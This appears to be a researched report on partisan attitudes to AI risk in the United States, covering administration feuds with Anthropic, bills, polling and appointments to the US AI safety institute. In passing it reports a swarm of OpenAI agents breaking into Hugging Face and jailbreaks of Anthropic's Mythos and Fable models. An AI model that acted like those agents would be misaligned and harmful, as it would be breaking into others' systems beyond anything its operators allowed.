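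Amodei replied mainly by citing SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption to protect startups. The charge of regulatory capture is weak for this law because the direct cost falls on Anthropic and its biggest rivals. It would be stronger for a general licensing system, or for SB 53 if legislators later lowered the threshold.

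Each side also questioned the other's motives. 404 Media observed that many of the industry's critics agree with Sacks that talk of danger makes AI companies seem more powerful and valuable. It added that working for the president gave Sacks and Musk a better way to shape regulation in their own interest. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern. Their motives would not settle the dispute, since people can sincerely favor rules that help their own company, and bad faith would not show that AI was safe.

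By September 2026, Trump and his allies were giving conflicting explanations for the AI industry's safety warnings. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump's allies in Silicon Valley saw the warnings as a ploy by dominant companies to lock in favorable regulation. Sacks added that companies worried about the pace could slow down on their own. Trump, however, asked why an industry's leaders would want regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). If the rules would bankrupt these companies, their leaders are unlikely to want them for commercial advantage.

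### Anthropic's conflicts with the administration

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over how the military could use its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the government would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. On February 27, 2026, Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk.

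The disagreement was about who decides how the military uses a product it buys, and a supplier run by Republicans could have had the same one. But Sacks posted about Biden's former staff two days after Trump's order, and conservative commentators then presented the contract dispute and the hiring as connected.

Two courts reached different conclusions about the government's conduct, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The California ruling supports the view that officials punished the company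 for what it said, but does not show that they did so because they thought of Anthropic as Democratic.

A second conflict began over a technical problem in June 2026, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that people could "jailbreak" (get around the safeguards of) Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. The next day the government imposed export controls so strict that Anthropic took both models offline. An official complained that Anthropic had known about the danger and released the model anyway, while Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

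Axios's *They screwed us* attributed much of this conflict to poor communication and personality clashes, and reported that personal dislike had also played some part in the Pentagon dispute. Party affected how officials regarded the technical advice. Anthropic had enlisted a cybersecurity expert whom the administration viewed as a "radical Democrat". That label gave officials a reason to discount the expert's opinion without examining it, although it had no bearing on whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

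The June conflict also shows that the administration considered at least one AI risk serious enough to restrict a leading company's best products. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described the controls as effectively a licensing regime that could eventually affect other AI developers. Sacks had warned that Anthropic wanted rules of roughly this kind. By the time Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter imposing the controls, Sacks had given up his day-to-day role and joined PCAST, and Lutnick had gained influence over AI policy.

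### Democrats and the "AI oligarchs"

Democrats and their allies have also given party cues, often by linking AI companies to Trump and to concentrated wealth. Trump made that link easier in December 2025, when he ordered his administration to sue states that tried to regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, argued that the order was part of how Trump's movement and big technology companies were courting each other at consumers' expense. They thought candidates of either party could campaign against AI's harms, but their account suited Democrats better.

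Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, made concentrated wealth central to the issue. In March 2026 he and Democratic Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to pause data center construction. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, he objected to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" decide the country's future.

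On September 3, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, presented the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

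*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The first is so broad that people could reasonably dispute whether it already covers some existing models. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

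A Republican who learns about superintelligence from this bill also learns about a ban, a new agency and prison sentences. Campbell and Kay's experiments on solution aversion suggest that these measures would make that person less willing to accept that the risk is real. Similar evidence of danger might seem more believable if it came with a testing program that both parties had proposed.

Sanders and Casar do not speak for all Democrats. In September, Basu described the party as alarmed by the warnings but divided over whether to shut development down. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan committee with subpoena power, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews. Former President Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority. If Democrats do so, they could gain issue ownership of AI safety before they agree on a policy.

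The party associations also conflict with each other. Sacks places Anthropic among the Democrats, while Sanders attacks the leaders of AI companies generally as "AI oligarchs," including those the Trump administration has fought. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and repeated the demand for a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

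### Republicans who want AI rules

A Senate vote in the summer of 2025 is some of the strongest evidence that warnings about AI had no settled party label. Senators voted 99 to 1 to reject a provision in Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years. Almost every Republican senator opposed the provision, as Anthropic had, so support for letting states regulate AI went far beyond one company and its allies.

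But the vote is a poor measure of concern about catastrophic risk. Common Dreams noted that the provision would have stopped states from regulating chatbots that harm children, and some senators may just have been defending their states' powers. Mike Kennedy, a Republican representative from Utah, told NOTUS that states could show the federal government how to regulate AI well. NOTUS also quoted advice that Republican candidates tell voters, especially young ones, that they "do not side with Big Tech".

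Josh Hawley of Missouri has been the most active Republican senator on the issue. He and Blumenthal introduced a bill to create a federal program for evaluating advanced AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they pressed congressional leaders in September 2026 to hold a vote on their AI legislation. Hawley was also investigating AI's "existential risk". Meanwhile, John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was working with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a narrower plan that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them.

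Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Hawley's "populist push" had exposed a split within the Republican Party over Trump's hands-off approach to AI and the billionaires behind it. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) observed that opposition to AI has also put Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, on the same side as Sanders.

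Populists in both parties often have different worries from the researchers who test models. Nathan Sanders and Schneier found progressives and Trump voters opposing data centers together because of energy costs and environmental damage, concerns that don't require any view about whether AI could escape human control. Hawley and Blumenthal responded to these concerns in February 2026 with a bill requiring data centers to have their own power sources.

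### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in gave people who feared uncontrolled AI an incident to cite. By September Amodei was citing it as a reason to slow development, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman were also calling for more government oversight. The warnings therefore no longer came mainly from a company the White House distrusted.

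Trump rejected the warnings on September 14 in a series of social media posts, calling himself "the Hoax Buster." He suggested that the people calling for AI guardrails had also warned about climate change, which he called a hoax too, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump put AI fears in the same category as the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Sacks had already blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated operation tied to the election season.

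These posts were the most direct party cue so far. Earlier attacks had targeted Biden's order or Anthropic's motives, but Trump was now telling supporters that the danger itself was an invention spread by Democrats. The comparison with climate change gave people who already rejected climate warnings a reason to treat AI warnings the same way. Vance and Johnson backed him.

Many Republicans did not share Trump's view of AI risk. Lawmakers who usually support him told MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis said, "It's not a hoax." Senator Kevin Cramer called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Senator John Kennedy worried that AI systems could become something like an independent species that no longer works for people. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally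 running for the Senate in Michigan, said that Amodei's warning had convinced him of the need to slow development.

Johnson defended Trump by narrowing the hoax claim to the prediction that everyone would be dead in ten years. He also found the timing suspicious, 49 days before an election. Other Republicans in Congress dismissed the warnings as a money grab. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) described these members as trusting the technology while distrusting the largest companies that make it. That distrust leads them to ignore the companies' warnings, while it leads Sanders and Hawley, who share it, to want the companies restrained.

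Trump's own position softened after the September posts. He set up the Super Intelligence Force in October. In November, days after Republicans lost heavily in the midterm elections, he told CBS that he did not mind guardrails and was open to working with Democrats on them. He added that regulation must not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

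The timing suggests that electoral pressure may have influenced Trump as much as any new evidence about AI. The change was also limited. Later that month, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his administration opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

Hawley responded to the midterms by urging Republicans to pass AI legislation, including a national moratorium on data centers, in the six weeks left before they lost their Senate majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had proposed such a moratorium in March.

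## How closely party now predicts views on AI risk and trust in AI experts

By autumn 2026, party predicted a member of Congress's position on AI fairly well and a voter's position much less well. Opinion of AI scientists barely differed by party when researchers last measured it, in early 2025. The party gap varied a lot from question to question.

More Democrats than Republicans could worry about AI without anybody thinking of the worry as Democratic, so a party gap doesn't by itself show that the worry has a party label. Polls on which party would handle AI better come closer to measuring a label, because they record what people associate with each party.

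### Members of Congress

In 2026, Anusha Mathur of NOTUS used public statements and bills to try to classify every member of Congress by attitude to AI. Mathur found enough material on 256 members, a little under half of the total, and rated each as generally positive, generally critical or mixed. Nearly 70% of the Republicans in this group were positive, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15% of the members in each party took the position typical of the other.

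Mathur calls the method "inherently subjective". A member would probably count as "critical" for sponsoring a bill to protect state AI laws and as "positive" for calling for faster permits for AI infrastructure, but neither requires a view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. A senator who wanted data centers built quickly and dangerous models tested thoroughly would be hard to classify. The count is therefore a better guide to how members feel about regulation and the industry than to how they judge the risk. It also leaves out members who have said little about AI. Their views may be weaker, so the gap across all of Congress could be smaller.

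Mathur emailed every member to check the results. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements. Many Democratic offices objected to the word "critical". Mathur moved about a dozen Democrats out of that category, which lowered its share by about nine percentage points. One of them, Dave Min of California, had warned of "a revolution on our hands" and then sent a statement that also praised AI's innovations. The only Republican office to ask for a change wanted to move from "mixed" to "positive". Republican voters are therefore getting a clearer cue from their politicians than Democratic voters are.

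### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about regulating AI before it became a subject of national debate. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships twice, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. In 2022, 75% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government". In 2023, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans agreed, so the gap halved from 32 points to 16.

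Officials in both parties expected mostly the same benefits and harms from AI. They differed more about policy, and Democrats were more supportive even of rules that would make AI systems safe, robust and fair. Jacobson and colleagues found a similar pattern among state legislators in 2021. Both surveys came before Biden's October 2023 executive order, so they don't measure current views. But they suggest that more attention to AI doesn't have to push the parties apart, because the first surge of attention brought Republican officials closer to Democratic ones.

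### Worry among the public

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but by 2025 the parties were about equally worried. The Pew Research Center asked people in several surveys whether the increased use of AI made them more concerned than excited (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). The share of Democrats who were more concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025, while the share of Republicans fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. Based on the 2023 figures, an observer would probably have expected concern about AI to become associated with Republicans.

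By autumn 2026 Democrats were clearly more concerned about AI than Republicans. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September AP-NORC poll in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said that AI was developing too quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) includes a poll for The Economist from a few days earlier, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. These questions differ from Pew's, so the change from a one-point gap to gaps of more than 20 points is not a measured trend, but the gap has probably widened. Fox News found that worry about AI rose by ten points among Democratic voters in the two years to December 2025, compared with seven points among all voters.

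The gap between the parties also depends on which risk the poll asks about. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll in which majorities in both parties saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems (73% of Americans overall) and that it would eliminate many jobs. Among Democrats, 40% saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans. The widest gap was over economic inequality, which 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw as a high risk.

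Democrats and Republicans disagreed about inequality long before AI, and that disagreement seems to have carried over to AI. Hacking, one of the main dangers the US institute tests for, has much less of a partisan history. If the institute reported that a model was dangerously good at hacking, it would be describing a kind of danger that most people in both parties already take seriously.

The gap over inequality may also be recent. In December 2025, Fox News found that more than four in ten Democrats and a similar share of Republicans expected AI to increase income inequality. Fox News asked what people expected, while ABC asked about a "high risk", so wording could account for part of the difference between the two results.

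### Human control, speed and China

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. The two groups also gave similar answers about protecting workers and promoting innovation. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press article about the poll, Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China, while Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm.

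Two people can want human control equally and still disagree about speed, if one of them thinks slowing down would let China take the lead. There were signs of this in a September Politico poll, reported in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). In the poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize a lead over other countries. Party may therefore have more to do with what people would give up to reduce the risk than with whether they believe in it.

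Agreement about human control is weaker evidence than it looks, because few people would tell a pollster that control over AI is unimportant, and the question mentioned no tradeoff.

### Regulation and the government that would carry it out

Most people in both parties want more AI regulation, though the share is larger among Democrats. In early 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5, 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters favored stricter rules, according to 蕃新聞's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

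The gap was smaller on a question about testing. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked about a formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release. According to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported it. Advocacy groups have an interest in the results of such polls, but an independent poll also found broad support for safety requirements. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed development. Only 9% were opposed, too few to make up a majority of Republicans.

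Republican voters therefore want more regulation than most of the Republican members of Congress whom NOTUS classified. The theory of elite cues predicts that voters will eventually move toward their politicians' positions. Republican voters became less worried about AI after 2023, but by October 2026 they had not adopted the party leadership's position on regulation.

Trust in the government is separate from trust in AI experts. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, Pew found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The pattern was reversed for the European Union, which 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted. The most likely explanation is that people trust a government more when their own party runs it. If so, the US institute could gain one party's trust and lose the other's whenever the presidency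 changes parties.

Republicans' trust in the Trump administration on AI is also limited. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of them said it was not taking AI's risks seriously enough. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found in September that 57% of Americans thought Trump had handled AI poorly, seven points more than in March. It also found that Republicans opposed a data center in their own community by 52% to 18%, despite the president's enthusiasm for building them.

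The table below collects the main party gaps. A positive gap means that more Democrats than Republicans gave the answer.

| Answer | Poll, dates and sample | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree that "AI should be regulated by the government" | Local officials survey, May–June 2023, 504 elected officials | 84% | 68% | +16 | Hatz and colleagues |
| Trust the US "a lot or some" to regulate AI effectively | Pew, March 24–30, 2025, 3,605 adults | 36% | 54% | −18 | Anderson and Bishop |
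| "More concerned than excited" about the increased use of AI in daily life | Pew, June 9–15, 2025, 5,023 adults | 51% | 50% | +1 | Anderson and Bishop |
| Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | Annenberg, February 17–March 20, 2026, 1,330 adult citizens | 77% | 53% | +24 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Support a "formal review process" before wide release of the most advanced models | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 76% | 64% | +12 | Miami Herald |
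| AI risks are "very serious" | Economist/YouGov, September 18–21, 2026 | 53% | 29% | +24 | YouGov |
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026, 2,140 adults | 76% | 54% | +22 | Labow |
| Support stricter government regulation of AI | Reuters/Ipsos, six days to October 5, 2026, registered voters | 80% | 61% | +19 | 蕃新聞 |
| "High risk" of human extinction | ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026, adults | 40% | 24% | +16 | ABC News |
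| "High risk" of increasing economic inequality | ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026, adults | 66% | 36% | +30 | ABC News |

Small differences between the rows mean little, because pollsters ask different questions and define party membership differently. Pew and Annenberg, for example, count independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

### Opinion of AI companies

AI companies have started to acquire their own party label, which is mostly Republican. OpenAI's reputation score in the Axios Harris rankings of well-known companies was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). The newspaper reports gaps in the same direction for Nvidia, Meta and X. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to say their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, by 44% to 35%. The 35% figure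 is hard to reconcile with the newspaper's statement that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies.

Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of only one point. It ranked 15th of the 100 companies, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Harris published these ratings in May 2026, seven months after Sacks first accused Anthropic of fear-mongering and about three months after Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products. The officials who treated Anthropic as a Democratic company had apparently not persuaded the public to see it that way, perhaps because most people had not followed the dispute.

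### Which party voters prefer on AI

Pollsters disagreed in September 2026 about whether voters favored either party on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans more, 42% to 40%, a lead within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), Democrats led 42% to 29% among registered voters. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job.

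The answer options strongly affect how many people name a party. Only 44% did so in the AP-NORC poll, which reported "neither" as an answer. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it, and 71% named a party. In Fox News's April poll, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, leaving almost nobody undecided. Many people who name a party when pressed probably have no firm preference.

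A "neither" option can also hide a lead. If the 39% who trusted neither party had been forced to choose and had split 60 to 40 for the Democrats, the Democratic lead would have grown from two points to about ten, close to Quinnipiac's result.

That cannot explain why the Times and Quinnipiac polls disagreed, since most people named a party in both. Quinnipiac also didn't simply interview a more Democratic group of voters, because the two polls nearly matched on the economy. Democrats led on that issue by seven points in one poll and six in the other, but the polls were 15 points apart on AI. Wording may have contributed, because the Times asked which party voters trusted more and Quinnipiac asked which could do a better job. Sampling error probably contributed too, since the error on a lead is almost twice the error on each party's share.

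Timing may also help explain why the polls differ. The Times released its poll the morning after Trump's "hoax" posts, so it must have conducted most of its interviews before them. Rasmussen and AP-NORC both conducted theirs afterward, but AP-NORC found almost no Democratic lead, so the posts cannot fully explain the difference.

On this evidence, neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the midterms, although the Democrats may have had a slight edge. Of the seven issues Quinnipiac asked about, AI had the largest share of voters with no opinion, at 16%. In the Times poll, Democrats led by 32 points among voters under 30, while Republicans led by 15 among those aged 45 to 64.

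Naming politicians makes opinion look much more partisan. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on AI regulation, and 73% of Democrats but only 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was still the smallest of the eight issues in the survey. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

### Opinion of AI scientists

The best evidence about experts comes from *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), which compared opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. In each survey, about 1,500 to 1,700 American adults rated a group of scientists from 1 to 5 on 13 points, such as whether they are trustworthy, share the respondent's values and take responsibility for mistakes.

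AI scientists received the lowest ratings. In February 2025 they scored 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.62 for climate scientists in late 2023. Their lowest score, 2.33, was on the item about unintended consequences.

Liberals and conservatives disagreed much less about AI scientists than about climate scientists or scientists in general. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, and scientists in general 0.85 points higher. For AI scientists, the difference was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in ratings of climate scientists and 2% of the variation in the 2025 ratings of AI scientists. It also predicted whether people supported federal funding for climate science, but not for AI research.

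The gap may be small because two tendencies offset each other. Liberals rate scientists of every kind higher, while Republicans have become more favorable to AI companies. If both tendencies continued, conservatives could end up trusting AI scientists more than liberals do. The fall from 0.48 to 0.28 fits that explanation, although two surveys are limited evidence.

These results are also hard to apply to AI risk expertise, because most people probably take "AI scientist" to mean someone who builds AI, not someone who tests it for dangers. A person who fears AI might distrust the builders and trust the testers, and the survey would record only the distrust. The survey also measured ideology instead of party.

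The last of these ratings date from February 2025, before most of the attacks on "doomers" and Anthropic. In early 2026 Annenberg, which ran those surveys, asked Americans about AI's effects and regulation but did not report new ratings of AI scientists. No one else appears to have used the scale since. Pollsters have largely not measured public opinion of the specialists who test models, including the staff of the US institute.

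### Which attitudes carry a party label

Among members of Congress, attitudes to AI and its regulation clearly carry a party label. Going by the NOTUS classification, someone who guessed that members with a positive view of AI were Republicans and that critical members were Democrats would be right about four times in five.

Among voters, views on AI risk are a poor guide to party. If there were equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, someone who guessed that a person worried about AI's speed was a Democrat would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure would be about 65% for people who call AI's risks very serious, but only 54% for supporters of a government review before release. Concern about hacking and the wish to keep AI under human control do not seem to predict party.

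Politicians and their aides choose who runs the testing and advisory bodies, so the strong party label on AI risk expertise in Washington could affect appointments even while the public's views remain mixed.

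## How political vetting affects who leads and staffs the bodies

A party label can affect which specialists apply for a technical post, whom officials consider and clear, and whom they later remove. Removals leave the most evidence because reporters notice them, while outsiders rarely see a shortlist. Most of what is known about vetting for AI risk expertise therefore comes from the US institute, which lost three directors between February 2025 and July 2026, including one who lasted only days.

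### Staff objections to Paul Christiano

The first reported fight over an appointment began inside NIST, under a Democratic president. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff and scientists had threatened to resign if the institute hired the AI researcher Paul Christiano for a senior, non-political post. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the long-term future should have priority, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source said the agency had rushed the hiring, and the choice reportedly came directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

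Raimondo went ahead and made Christiano head of AI safety the following month, to design and run tests for capabilities that could threaten national security. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he had led a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models behave as people intend. He had also launched a project, later part of the nonprofit METR, to test companies' models independently, which was very close to the work the institute wanted done.

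VentureBeat's report of a revolt rests on two anonymous sources, and a press account reproduced in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* called the report controversial. VentureBeat quoted no NIST scientist by name, but it did quote Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who considered Christiano "extremely qualified" to work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Kaushik also sympathized with the scientists. NIST was known for methodical measurement and was now trying to evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models.

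These objections were not partisan. The staff were reportedly worried about the effective altruism movement's influence on their science, and the official who overruled them was a Democrat. In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee had raised a related concern, criticizing NIST for not being transparent about planned research grants. One possible recipient was RAND, a think tank with links to the movement.

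Not all of the institute's leaders came from that movement. Raimondo announced four other appointees with Christiano: a Stanford political scientist, a former manager of military and intelligence research programs, a Commerce Department administrator and an official from the White House's AI office. But the episode put Christiano's ties to effective altruism and the phrase "AI doomer" into news coverage of the institute well before Republicans controlled its appointments.

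### Elizabeth Kelly's departure and the threatened layoffs

The departure of Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, is weak evidence of vetting. She left on February 5, 2025, about two weeks after Trump's inauguration, but senior officials often leave when the presidency changes hands. The director of NIST had left a few weeks earlier to run a private standards organization. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kelly announced her departure on LinkedIn after a year in the post, during which the institute had reached agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. It gave no indication that anyone forced her out.

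Kelly's next job, as head of "beneficial deployments" at Anthropic, probably had more effect on later appointments. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials may have contributed to its bad relationship with Trump's technology advisers.

Two weeks after Kelly left, the administration appeared ready to dismiss much of the institute's staff. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, described plans to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The plans covered employees still on probation, which usually lasts for the first year. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new.

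Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) noted that officials might have been targeting the institute for its work or might simply have chosen the people easiest to fire. One reason to suspect that its work was the motive is that the administration had not invited institute employees to the Paris summit, where Vance spoke dismissively of AI safety. But the administration was firing probationary employees across the government, and the expected cuts at NIST would also have removed more than half the staff of a program to subsidize American chip factories. Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary, had also praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing.

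The actual cuts were much smaller. Axios' *DOGE cuts NIST staff* (2025) reported that NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on March 3. Of these, 42 worked in the chip program's offices, and none of the 73 were technical staff. The probation rules gave officials an easy way to dismiss scientists for their views, but they did not use it. The threat of cuts may still have persuaded some scientists to leave.

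A new administration could make a reasonable case for replacing such staff. If the people who test AI are more cautious than the officials voters have elected, their caution might slow the policy those officials want. Frazier (2025) replies in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* that NIST mostly carries out policies that others set. Jim Secreto, Raimondo's former deputy chief of staff, told Axios that even an administration that wanted to change policy would do better to keep its nonpartisan technical staff. Their arguments are more convincing for people who run tests than for a director, who helps decide what to test.

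### Three accounts of Collin Burns's removal

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead the institute. Within days the department replaced him with Chris Fall. There are three accounts of what happened.

The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, summarizes the Post as saying that officials removed Burns after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. According to Goldman, unnamed administration officials also told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment.

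The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department selected Fall while Burns was still onboarding. The article originally said that Burns would leave the institute, but the Daily Signal corrected this, apparently because its editors did not think he had fully started.

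The Commerce Department gave no reason for dropping Burns. An official thanked him for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. A spokesman praised Fall's "scientific leadership".

The accounts differ on whether Burns had begun the job. Democratic Representative Ro Khanna wrote in a letter to Lutnick that Burns was removed four days into the job (Khanna, 2026). The accounts differ less on the cause. The Post's sources and the Daily Signal's would both be right if the department selected Fall during Burns's onboarding because the White House objected to Anthropic.

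The speed of the replacement gives the Daily Signal's account some support. Its article named Fall as the next director on April 23, a day before the Post's report. The department must have either found a new director very quickly or already had Fall in mind. Neither possibility rules out an objection to Anthropic.

### What counted against Burns

Burns's work at Anthropic is the only explanation that reporters have attributed to sources inside the government, although the sources are anonymous. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, but there is no report that officials objected to that job, so working at an AI company was probably not the problem in itself.

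The administration was by then in court with Anthropic, which makes this explanation more plausible. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that the White House had at one point considered an executive order to remove Anthropic from government. Any administration in court with a company might hesitate to let a recent employee of that company run the office that tests its products, whichever party the employee supported.

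But the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in the same month that the Commerce Department dropped Burns, and Trump told CNBC around that time that the company was "shaping up". The quarrel may have hurt Burns more than it hurt Anthropic's products, since an official could value the company's technology and still not want its former staff in charge of testing.

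The company's party label may also have played a part. Valerie Wirtschafter, a guest on Brookings' *Does the Anthropic-Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI*, said the White House seemed to see Anthropic as more "risk minded" or "Biden administration coded" than its competitors. If so, officials who objected to Burns's employer were partly objecting to the party they associated with it. However, Wirtschafter was giving an impression of the Pentagon dispute, not describing the decision about Burns.

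There is little sign that officials rejected Burns for his views on AI risk. Published accounts do not mention anything he had said or written about the subject. The administration was also becoming more interested in testing. By early May, the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said companies should release powerful models only after they had been "proven safe", and compared the process to drug approval. The Commerce Department was hiring Fall to lead much the same work Burns would have led.

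Goldman notes that the administration presented its interest in testing as a response to immediate national security threats, such as hacking, and gave less attention to ethics or existential danger. Officials who wanted better tests for hacking might still have been suspicious of a researcher known for warning about human extinction. None of the accounts mentions such suspicion of Burns.

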